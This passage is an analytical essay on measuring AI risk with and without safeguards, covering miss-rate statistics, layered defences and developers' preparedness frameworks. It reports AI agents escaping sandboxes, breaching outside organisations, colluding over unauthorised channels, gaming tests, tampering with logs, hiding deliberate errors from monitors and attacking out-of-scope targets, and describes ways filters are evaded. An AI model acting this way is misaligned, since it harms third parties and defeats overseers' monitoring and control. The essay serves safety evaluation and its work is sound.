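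Another language model simulated the response to every command, so Astra could not reach any real network or person. The researchers had a language model write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times, with a limit of 200 turns per run.

The test ran with Astra's cyber classifiers turned off. The model kept everything OpenAI had trained into it, including its refusals and its training to stay within its authorised scope, so this was a filters-off test rather than a test of a helpful-only model. AISI thinks OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

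Astra carried out a complete attack on simulated software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did. These figures are lower bounds for the scenarios tested, because some runs reached their limit while the model was still stuck at an early stage.

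The researchers designed the scenarios to bring the behaviour out, so the results don't estimate how often it would occur in Astra's ordinary work. The model may also have detected that its surroundings were simulated. Souly and colleagues believe this could explain some of the attacks, though they still find the behaviour concerning. They ran every scenario with the classifiers off, so the results don't show how often the classifiers would miss an attack and can't be converted into a net figure.

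The models rank in the opposite order in OpenAI's own test, where GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to attack the security systems around it and Astra never did. Both tests ran without production safeguards, but they tempted the models to misbehave in different ways. An overall rate of misbehaviour without safeguards would have to cover many more situations than either test does.

### Objections to gross figures

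Developers can object that the system without safeguards is hypothetical. OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy results this way, pointing out that the released version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter protections and that wider access requires extra vetting. AISI also mentions barriers between a test result and a real attack. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an attacker would have to get past the safeguards and monitoring, gain a foothold in the target's network, and avoid or outpace its security team.

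This is a fair point about the public product, but parts of the hypothetical system already exist. Some vetted customers get models that refuse less, Anthropic's filters did not run on contractor chats for almost a year, and anyone who stole a model could run it without filters. The figure without safeguards can also give early warning of what open-weight models will be able to do. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so if that lag holds, a model that anyone can download could match its unfiltered abilities between January and April 2027. After the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre already advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

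A different objection is that a safety case needs only one sufficient argument. AISI has published a template for "inability" arguments, which hold that a model lacks the ability to cause the harm, and an example safety case that relies on safeguards instead. A developer that can prove inability learns nothing more by testing the safeguards, and it might seem that one that can prove its safeguards are good enough has no need to test the model without them.

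The first half of this is right, but it is no reason to leave out the gross figure, because an inability argument consists of one. The second half has the problem shown by Systems A and B, since how good a filter has to be depends on what would happen without it. A developer could avoid the test by assuming that its model is as dangerous as any model could be and building safeguards to match. This would be sound if the safeguards covered every pathway, but outsiders would still not know how dangerous it would be if one of them failed.

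There may also be no version of the model without safeguards to measure. If the developer removed dangerous material from the training data, every version of the model has had that safeguard. Training a second model on unfiltered data just for comparison could cost as much as training the first.

Most decisions, though, depend on what an attacker could turn the model into, not on what it would have been like with different training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that data filtering works in open-weight protein models but may not survive fine-tuning. A tester can therefore try to train the missing knowledge back in and measure the result. If a realistic effort fails, the gross figure should include the effect of the filtering, and the developer can say that it does. If the effort succeeds, the gross figure should describe the retrained model.

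The most serious practical objection is that running a model without safeguards is dangerous. In July 2026 AISI tested seven models in 122 runs with their cyber classifiers off and internet access on. In ten of those runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. AISI admitted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. The agents had a list of systems they could attack, but OpenAI notes that they had been given no explicit rules for using the internet. A commentator quoted by SecurityBrief UK pointed out that an alert person, not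 a technical barrier, had stopped the attack.

These models still had their trained refusals, and a helpful-only model could be worse. Testing can be made safer, however. AISI used a complete simulation in September, kept the internet off for Zero Energy, and has changed the security of its test systems. But restricted tests can be less realistic. AISI had originally allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it, and a model may detect that it is in a simulation. Testing without safeguards is one of the developer's own uses of a model, so its risk belongs in the net figure along with the other pathways.

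Publishing the results could also help attackers by showing them which model is most worth stealing or which methods bring out its abilities. Bowen and colleagues suggest requiring developers to disclose capabilities with and without safeguards to approved government bodies, while holding public reports only to a minimum standard of transparency. A public report could then give the score and the human baseline but leave out the prompts, the tools and the model's answers.

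Channels for confidential disclosure already exist. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In one project under these agreements, CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and built an attack from them that worked about half the time. The arrangement let OpenAI learn of the flaws without the public learning of them. In the EU, developers must give evaluators versions of their models with few safeguards. Confidential disclosure leaves the public dependent on what the institutes choose to publish, and a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement.

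The last objection, and the hardest to answer, is about misalignment. Testers can study misuse by removing the filter and measuring what the model would help a person do. But in misalignment the danger comes from the model's own tendencies, and the training that makes it behave well is part of the model. A helpful-only version might have different tendencies, so testing it would reveal little about the released version.

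A single gross figure therefore doesn't work for misalignment. Developers can instead measure whether the model could cause the harm if someone told it to, how often it tries without being told when outside controls are off, and how often those controls stop it. AISI's 29.2% measures only the second, and it depends heavily on how the instructions are worded. In the ten scenarios where early testing had produced the most unauthorised behaviour, Astra acted against targets outside the permitted scope in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added one sentence saying that anything not listed was off limits, it did so in 4 of 49.

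## How much may be subtracted for safeguards?

Calculating a net figure from a gross one requires estimating how much each safeguard stops. For a filter on a public chatbot, that means estimating its miss rate against both current and future attackers. Tests can support only a fairly modest claim about that rate. Assuming that several safeguards fail independently can produce much lower estimates, but incidents in 2026 give reasons to doubt that assumption.

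### Test sets

The simplest method is to send a fixed set of harmful requests to the protected model and count how many get a useful answer. A developer can easily repeat the test after every update, but its accuracy depends on the quality of the requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer would do this. Specialists write requests that represent the main ways of causing the harm in question. Graders then score each answer from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for as much help as a helpful-only version of the model would have given, so a vague or incomplete answer counts as a partial failure of the safeguards.

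*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* presents AISI's five principles for such tests as a step-by-step plan. As Clymer and colleagues apply them, the developer first states which harm the safeguards have to prevent and which attackers they have to stop. It then describes the safeguards, tests them and argues that the evidence is good enough. The order matters because a miss rate means little until the developer has said whose attempts it covers.

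### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose a filter blocks all 300 requests in a test. Its miss rate could still be above zero, since a filter that misses 0.5% of such requests would pass this test about 22% of the time. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

**(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%**

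If a safeguard misses nothing in testing, the upper limit on its miss rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials. With any higher miss rate, a test with no misses would have been less than 5% likely.

| Test result | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| No misses in 30 trials | 9.5% |
| No misses in 300 trials | 1.0% |
| One miss in 300 trials | 1.6% |
| No misses in 3,000 trials | 0.1% |

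System B, the invented system with a gross risk of 1,000 events a year, had a net risk of one event a year because its filter missed only 0.1% of them. If the developer tested the filter on 300 requests and it missed none, that would only support a net risk of at most ten events a year. Lowering that limit to one would take about 3,000 requests without a miss.

The trials must also be independent draws from the attempts the filter will face. If the testers wrote 30 requests and reworded each one ten times, and the filter gives the same result for every version of a request, they have effectively run only 30 trials, and the bound is nearly 10%.

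### Attackers who adapt

Even with a perfectly random sample and any number of trials, the bound describes only the average request of the kind sampled, but an attacker looks for requests that the filter misses. Someone who makes 300 independent attempts against a filter with a 1% miss rate has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Once attackers know of a gap, the filter may miss nearly all their requests while still missing only 1% in the original test.

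Red-teaming tests a safeguard against people who search in this way. The developer pays specialists to try to get past it, and they switch approaches when one fails. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, cites Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on synthetic examples that follow a set of written rules. The filters withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that makes a model answer almost any forbidden question, while the outside testers of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards had about 74 hours. Both figures show how much effort was not enough for those particular testers. They don't give a miss rate, and a better-resourced attacker might need less time.

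Automated attackers can try far more variations than people can. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an automated test of the protections around its models' hidden reasoning, which a competitor could use to train a copy. The attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Because both the model and the safeguards changed, the result doesn't isolate the effect of either. OpenAI also ran the test itself, and different attackers might do better than 0.2%. Still, relying on an old test is risky, because the original safeguards, which OpenAI had considered fit for release, failed more than half the time against a strong automated attacker.

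A bug bounty extends the search to outsiders by paying them for flaws they report. OpenAI raised its rewards for security researchers in November 2026, according to Hale (2026), *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*. Clymer and colleagues also propose that the developer buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls below what an amateur attacker might pay. The price is itself useful evidence of roughly what it costs to get past the safeguards without any skill. An unclaimed reward is harder to interpret, because the safeguard may be strong, few people may have tried, or someone may have found a gap and sold it elsewhere.

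After release, a developer can also check real traffic. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a system in which probes that use little compute scan a model's internal activity, and an AI reviewer that uses more compute examines whatever they flag. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes passed, which lets it estimate the probes' miss rate. Suppose the probes flag 800 real problems in a week and the reviewer finds ten more in the random sample. Since the sample covers a twentieth of the unflagged activity, the probes probably missed about 200 problems, for a miss rate of about 200 out of 1,000, or 20%.

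This estimate counts only what the reviewer recognises. If the probes and the reviewer both miss the same kind of behaviour, the true miss rate is higher than estimated. OpenAI also skips the probes for its most advanced training runs and for internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and sends that activity straight to the reviewer. The 5% sample therefore provides no information about misses there.

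### From attacker effort to remaining risk

These methods produce results in different units, such as percentages, hours and prices. Clymer and colleagues convert the results into the time an attacker has to spend, then estimate how many attackers would spend that long. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents their work as a way to connect safeguard tests with decisions.

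The developer first has each red-team member work through the set of harmful requests and records how many they complete over time. Banning testers would interrupt the work, so the developer only tells them when a real user would have been banned. It adds hours for each such ban, based on a second team's estimate of how long it takes to get around the identity checks. It then combines the testers' results into one curve that relates time spent to harmful requests completed.

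The next step also requires estimates of how likely an attacker is to succeed after a given amount of work and how long attackers are willing to keep trying. These estimates come partly from surveys of experts. The paper considers only novices, whom it defines as people with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend.

As an invented example, suppose 100 novices a year consider causing a certain harm, and 5% of those who put in the necessary time succeed.

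| Situation | Weeks of work needed | Novices willing to do it | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 40 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10 | 40 | 2.0 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 25 | 10 | 0.5 |

Gross risk is two events a year and net risk is 0.5, so the safeguard credit is 1.5 events a year. The method's final output is marginal risk, which is net risk minus the risk without any assistant, here 0.3 events a year.

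The safeguards in the example have an effective miss rate of 25%, because a quarter of the gross risk remains. This rate can differ greatly from the share of harmful requests that a filter misses. A filter might block 99% of them and still leave a quarter of the risk, if the most determined people are willing to work through the delay. If somebody publishes a jailbreak that cuts the delay from 15 weeks to one, and 38 novices are willing to spend 11 weeks, net risk rises to 1.9 events a year. Almost all the credit for safeguards is then lost, although the filter has not changed.

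Clymer and colleagues therefore make the credit depend on what the developer does after release. Their hypothetical developer keeps attacking its own safeguards and has to fix them, or restrict access, before the estimated risk exceeds a limit. They assume this response takes a month, a figure they call arbitrary. Their argument also includes a claim about how much risk would arise over the following month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working, and supporting that claim requires a gross figure. A month without safeguards would cause about 0.17 events in the example but 83 with System B, so a response time that is acceptable in the example could be disastrous with System B.

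The method is a much better basis for subtracting risk for safeguards than a single percentage, but it covers only one pathway, in which the assistant helps novices cause the harm. The argument includes a separate claim that the assistant can't cause the harm in any other way. A developer that also faces risks from thieves, vetted customers or its own agents would need other arguments for those risks. The method also requires the model to behave the same way in tests as in use, and a model that recognises tests might not.

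No developer has yet reached the standard of older safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

### Three layers that each miss 10%

Developers typically use several safeguards at once. Suppose a harmful request has to get past the model's own refusal, then a filter, then a monitor that can stop the conversation, and each misses 10% of attempts. If the three fail independently, the share of attempts that gets past all of them is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The developer of System B might have calculated its miss rate this way, without testing 3,000 requests.

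Independence here means that an attack that beats one layer is no more likely than any other attack to beat the next. Reliability engineers have long known that equipment often violates this assumption, as when a flood stops both a pump and its backup. They call this a common-cause failure, and the simplest way of allowing for it is the beta-factor model. In this model, β is the share of each layer's misses that come from a cause that defeats every layer at once. For n layers that each have a miss rate of q:

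**combined miss rate ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ**

If a tenth of each layer's misses share a cause, β is 10%. The shared cause lets 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of attempts through all the layers. Each layer also misses 9% of attempts for unrelated reasons, and these misses coincide by chance in 0.09³, or about 0.07%, of attempts. The total is about 1.07%, more than ten times the figure for independent layers. System B's net risk would be 10.7 events a year instead of one.

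| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Combined miss rate, three layers | Combined miss rate, four layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

If the layers were independent, adding a fourth would cut the miss rate by 90%. With β at 10%, it would cut the rate by only about 6%, so the developer would do better to find and remove the shared cause.

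The model is simplified, since a real cause might defeat only two of the three layers, but finding a value for β is harder to resolve. Engineers can estimate it from many years of equipment failure records, but AI safeguards are too new and change too often to have such records. Attackers also differ from physical causes of failure such as floods, because an attacker who has to beat all three layers has every reason to look for a weakness they share. A value of β measured on ordinary attacks could therefore be much too low for a skilled attacker.

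### What could make safeguards fail together?

One possible cause is that the layers assess requests in the same way. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people can get past filters built on language models by dividing a harmful task into harmless-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. It notes that refusal training has the first weakness too. If refusal training and a filter each check one request at a time, both may let every step through, and a third layer of the same kind would not help much.

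Safeguard layers can also depend on similar models. According to the Forum, a filter may be another copy of the model it protects. An argument that causes the model to treat a harmful request as innocent could then also work on the filter. The Forum notes that probes, a different kind of safeguard, might detect a problem even when the text looks harmless. But probes generally need retraining for each new model version, so an update could weaken them at the same time as it changes the model's refusals.

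Monitors can also miss the same misbehaviour. In OpenAI's sandbagging experiment, both monitors missed most of the errors that Astra made on purpose and tried to hide. A developer who had measured each monitor on less careful misbehaviour and multiplied their miss rates would have badly underestimated how many of these errors would get past both.

Safeguards can also fail together for reasons unrelated to how they judge text. Two barriers may run on the same server or accept the same password. One setting may exempt a group of users from several filters, and one overworked team may receive the alerts from every monitor. Testers may also switch off several safeguards at once to see what the model can do without them.

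### The 2026 incidents

Isolation was OpenAI's main safeguard when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) had run the test without its production classifiers and with reduced refusals to measure the models' full cyber ability. It described the environment as highly isolated, with network access only to an internal service for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through the research network and reached a machine with internet access. They then used stolen login details and further flaws to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database.

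OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run that used tools. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments, including an alert from a security monitoring tool on 27 June, about two weeks before the breach.

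| Safeguard | State during the July test | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and other trained behaviour | Reduced for the test | More training against unsafe behaviour across the stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards |
| Production classifiers | Off for the test | Stronger cyber protections during evaluations |
| Isolation | On, but the models got round it | Stricter sandboxes, fewer shared services, then training environments with no live internet |
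| Monitoring | Did not cover all runs with tools | Required for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Response to alerts | Missed or did not act on warnings | Staff who can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes have to pause the work |

Counting five safeguards here and multiplying their miss rates would have been a serious mistake. If three layers each miss 10% when running, but two are off, the combined miss rate is 10%, not the 0.1% that comes from multiplying all three. OpenAI may well be right that its production safeguards would have stopped the agents, but nobody can count those safeguards as reducing the risk in a test that ran without them.

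The agents also weakened the barriers between themselves. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised communication channel. They developed a general way of cheating on the test within four hours, and later tried to tamper with logs to fool the scoring program.

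Separate sandboxes provide little independent protection when the agents inside them can share what they learn. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents will find one is about 70%, and that agent can then tell the others through a shared channel. The attempt to change the logs points to another possible common cause of failure, since a monitor that relied on those logs could fail along with the scoring program. OpenAI's later guidelines recommend storing agents' records in a form that nobody can edit, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

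Anthropic's failures appear to have been simpler. In July 2026, the company disclosed that Claude models had got out of tests and breached three companies, an incident that Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* also mentions. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model did this in misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Mythos 5 had published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

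The two companies' incidents call for different corrections to a net figure. OpenAI's barrier was running and the models defeated it, so its miss rate was higher than the company thought. Anthropic had relied on its evaluations being set up correctly, and they weren't. Finding that error required checking the configuration of the evaluations that were running, because attacking a correctly configured copy of the barrier would not have revealed it. The breaches had begun about three months before Anthropic disclosed them.

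OpenAI has since tested its new monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the system in response to this incident, so we can infer little from this one success about how often it would miss a different attack. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, which they failed to do in June.

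A live case in September is better evidence. A model in training used a misconfigured part of the network to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. Isolation had failed again, but this time another layer caught the failure. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

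In October the company also used its strongest models to attack its own containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* groups the findings into three categories: escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These results are more informative than the replay because the models were looking for new weaknesses. They also suggest that a developer should retest containment with each stronger model, since it may get past barriers that stopped the previous one.

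### OpenAI's November account of layered protection

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI says that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It describes four layers: training the model to behave as intended, sandboxing, safeguards that block dangerous activity, and monitoring.

How much each layer contributes depends on the stage. During research, a model may not have finished its safety training, so OpenAI depends heavily on containment. It now keeps the training environment off the live internet and places several boundaries around it, including virtual machines and network controls. Once staff begin using a model, they can give it access to the internet, company messages and code, so sandboxing offers less protection. OpenAI then depends more on the model's training and on live monitoring. After public release, it also has to protect against misuse by many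 customers. A miss rate measured on the public product therefore can't be applied to an earlier stage, where some of the same safeguards may be weaker or absent.

OpenAI has also built a system that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. IT之家 reports that the control is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research projects don't each have to build their own off switch. This removes one way a badly configured project could disable both its sandbox and its off switch.

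### When may miss rates be multiplied?

Using several layers of safeguards is still worthwhile even if they are not fully independent. In the beta-factor example, three layers let through 1.07% of attempts, compared with 10% for one layer, so adding the other two prevents almost nine-tenths of the harm that one would let through. A single safeguard could not easily do as well. OpenAI argues that no system can guarantee complete prevention of cyber misuse without severely limiting defensive work, because attackers and defenders make many of the same requests. Layers can also work at different times, as in September, when monitoring detected a failure that isolation had not prevented.

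Adding layers has drawbacks. If three filters each wrongly block a different 1% of legitimate requests, together they block about 3%. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. Extra layers may also give staff a false sense of security if they assume a later layer will catch whatever they miss.

Whether a developer should use several layers of safeguards is a separate question from how much it may subtract from its risk estimate for them. Process-safety rules, for example, let engineers count protective layers separately only if the layers meet tests of independence. For AI safeguards, the most direct evidence of independence comes from running every layer on the same attacks. Normally the first layer stops most attacks, so testers don't see how the later layers would have handled them. Testers can instead let every attack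 continue and record which layers would have stopped it.

They can then calculate each layer's miss rate on the attacks that got past the earlier ones. Multiplying these conditional rates gives the right answer whether or not the layers are independent. In the example with β at 10%, they look like this:

| Layer | Miss rate on all attacks | Miss rate on attacks that passed the earlier layers |
|---|---|---|
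| First | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 10% | 18% |
| Third | 10% | 59% |

The third layer stops nine out of ten attacks when tested alone, but only about four out of ten of those that reach it. Multiplying the figures in the last column gives 1.07%. If the two columns had matched, multiplying the separate miss rates would have been justified, at least for attacks like those in the test.

Only 1.8% of attacks get past the first two layers in the example, so this kind of testing takes about 16,600 attacks to send 300 to the third. Automated attackers make this feasible, but they need to attack the whole stack and adapt to it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards both separately and together, because parts that work properly alone can have weaknesses in combination.

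Joint tests can't cover every future attack, so the design of the safeguards also matters. Credit for independence is more plausible if the layers examine different evidence, run on different models and servers, and don't all depend on one team or one set of credentials. OpenAI says it designed its new network controls so that compromising one workload or service does not by itself give access to the internet. Testers can check this by giving an attacker control of one part and seeing whether the rest still work. Neither a joint test nor a good design can establish that every layer was switched on for all the relevant traffic, so the developer also needs records showing this.

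A developer without this evidence can still count its best single layer, since the share of attempts that gets past all the layers can't exceed the share that gets past any one of them. For three layers that each miss 10%, the defensible upper bound is 10%, so System B's net risk could be up to 100 events a year instead of one.

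## Do developers report gross risk, net risk or both?

OpenAI reports both, but in different forms. It publishes test scores that show what a model can do with few or no safeguards, and uses them to decide whether the model needs stronger protection. It then judges how much risk remains with the safeguards in place, and releases the model only if it finds that risk acceptable. It states this judgement in words, writing of GPT-6 Astra that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". Anthropic also tests capabilities with safeguards off, and gives net risk a rating such as "low".

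When OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it could still rely on its assessment of gross risk alone. It believed that, even without safeguards, its most advanced models could not pose severe biological or cyber risks. If gross risk is acceptable, net risk must be too, so the developer doesn't need to know how well its safeguards work. OpenAI has since released models that it treats as highly capable in dangerous areas, including its first in cybersecurity in February 2026. Astra followed in September with an even higher level of cyber capability, so its release depended on the quality of its safeguards.

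Other developers also start from capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists an intention to test models without underestimating their full abilities, and a commitment to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the right protections are ready. METR adds that each policy takes its own approach to managing risk.

### What triggers safeguards and what permits release

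OpenAI's framework covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). It covers only severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. It has Critical capability if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

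OpenAI's test for whether a model has crossed a threshold comes close to measuring gross risk. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with its most capable settings and the best scaffolding available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, testers should also train the model further, since attackers would. The results go into a Capabilities Report, which the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, uses to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

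If it has, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the harm could happen in the planned deployment, match safeguards to each one, present evidence of how well they work, and assess the residual risk. The group then judges the risk "net of safeguards". It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find that the safeguards are not good enough. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

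| Capability level | What OpenAI has to do | What permits release |
|---|---|---|
| Below High | Usually nothing more under the framework | The capability finding itself |
| High, biological or cyber | Secure the weights and build safeguards before release | A judgement that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| High, self-improvement | Secure the weights | No separate misuse safeguards apply |
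| Critical, any kind | Have safeguards in place during development as well | The same judgement, which must also cover development |

OpenAI's framework applies to a new release only if the model might plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report covers, and OpenAI expects most releases to reuse earlier safeguards with little new testing. Reusing safeguards is sensible when the model and its users are much the same as before, but a miss rate measured on one model may not hold for the next, particularly for probes that need retraining. OpenAI does treat some changes as reasons to reassess a model it has already approved, including publishing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it.

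The framework also doesn't specify how effective a safeguard must be. OpenAI says that it chooses a measure for each safeguard and a level that the safeguard must reach. Its examples of measures include how much effort red-teamers need to succeed, how long staff take to fix a new jailbreak, and how much misbehaviour a monitor catches, but it sets no required values for any of them. System B would have nine more harmful events a year at a miss rate of 1% than at 0.1%, and either rate could count as sufficient.

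In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. An outside reviewer, ailabwatch, found the new version clearer than the old one about how tests and safeguards fit together in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. But the reviewer objected that the safeguards sections generally don't specify a level of assurance, which in effect leaves the framework "not much of a commitment". This criticism applies only to the framework's treatment of net risk. The capability thresholds also depend partly on judgement, but outsiders can at least compare them with test results.

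### From two scores to two reports

OpenAI's 2023 framework included a scorecard giving each model's risk level before and after safeguards. The company wrote in its 2025 change log that it had dropped "the flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model". It now assesses each safeguard separately.

The old approach can overstate how much safeguards reduce risk. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions in a weapons test correctly when it never refuses. After refusal training it declines 95% of the questions, so its score falls to 4%. But the testers asked the questions plainly, and anyone with a jailbreak that works every time could still get correct answers to 80% of them. The 4% score describes people who give up after the first refusal, and they are not the main worry.

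Testing safeguards against people who try to defeat them is therefore an improvement, but it makes risk with and without safeguards harder to compare, because the new findings are not on a single scale as the old levels were.

| | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Gross | Risk level before safeguards | Capability level, from the Capabilities Report |
| Net | Risk level after safeguards | Judgement of residual risk, from the Safeguards Report |
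| Effect of a better filter | Can lower the second level | Leaves the capability level unchanged |

OpenAI also removed the "low" and "medium" levels because they had not affected its decisions. The remaining labels, High and Critical, describe capability alone. Astra would still be Critical even if its filters were perfect, so a developer can't use a good filter to hide a dangerous capability. But there is no matching label for net risk. Readers might conclude from the "Critical" label that the released product is extremely dangerous, or from OpenAI's approval that the model is fairly harmless.

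OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the capability results in each category and its reasons for releasing a major model. It promises information about safeguards only for models beyond the High threshold. It does not promise to publish either internal report in full, so outsiders see a summary of the net assessment.

OpenAI notes that its two reports parallel those in Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy, and that it drew partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework when setting its criteria for which capabilities to track.

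### If a rival releases a similar model

If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards, the framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in that area. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

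Suppose that OpenAI's model and a rival's would each cause 100 harmful events a year without safeguards. OpenAI's filter misses 1% of them and the rival's misses 50%, so OpenAI's product causes one event a year and the rival's causes 50. If OpenAI loosened its filter until it missed 5%, its product would cause five events, and the total would rise from 51 to 55. Overall risk would increase by 8%, but OpenAI's own net risk would be five times as high. The clause refers to overall risk, so the larger the rival's contribution, the easier it is to call the increase small.

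The increase could also be smaller than four events, because some of the people who misuse OpenAI's model would otherwise have used the rival's. If all of them would have succeeded there, loosening the filter adds no events. The best argument for the clause is that strict safeguards on one product achieve little if attackers can easily switch to another. Keeping safeguards better than the rival's is a weak condition, since in the example it would allow any miss rate below 50%.

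Public acknowledgement at least lets readers know that the net standard has changed, but rivals can also affect the decision less visibly. The Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The duty to acknowledge a change applies to lowering the requirements and doesn't clearly cover this ordinary use of the baseline. A net judgement may therefore already include some reasoning about marginal risk.

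The capability thresholds are less exposed to this problem. For biological weapons, OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. A rival's release in 2026 can't raise that baseline, so it can't make a dangerous model count as less capable.

### A second framework for regulators

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It sets a much lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework does. A risk meets the threshold if the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

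As in the older framework, OpenAI's scale describes a model's capability, and the deployment decision depends on residual risk. The scale has three tiers, and the top cyber tier matches the Critical threshold almost word for word. OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. To judge this, it considers the size and probability of harm and adds a safety margin, but it doesn't state a numerical limit.

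OpenAI's example of a safety margin applies to capability. The company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. It did so with Astra on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. To apply a margin to safeguards instead, OpenAI could assume, for instance, that a filter misses twice as many attacks in use as in testing, and check whether the remaining risk is still acceptable.

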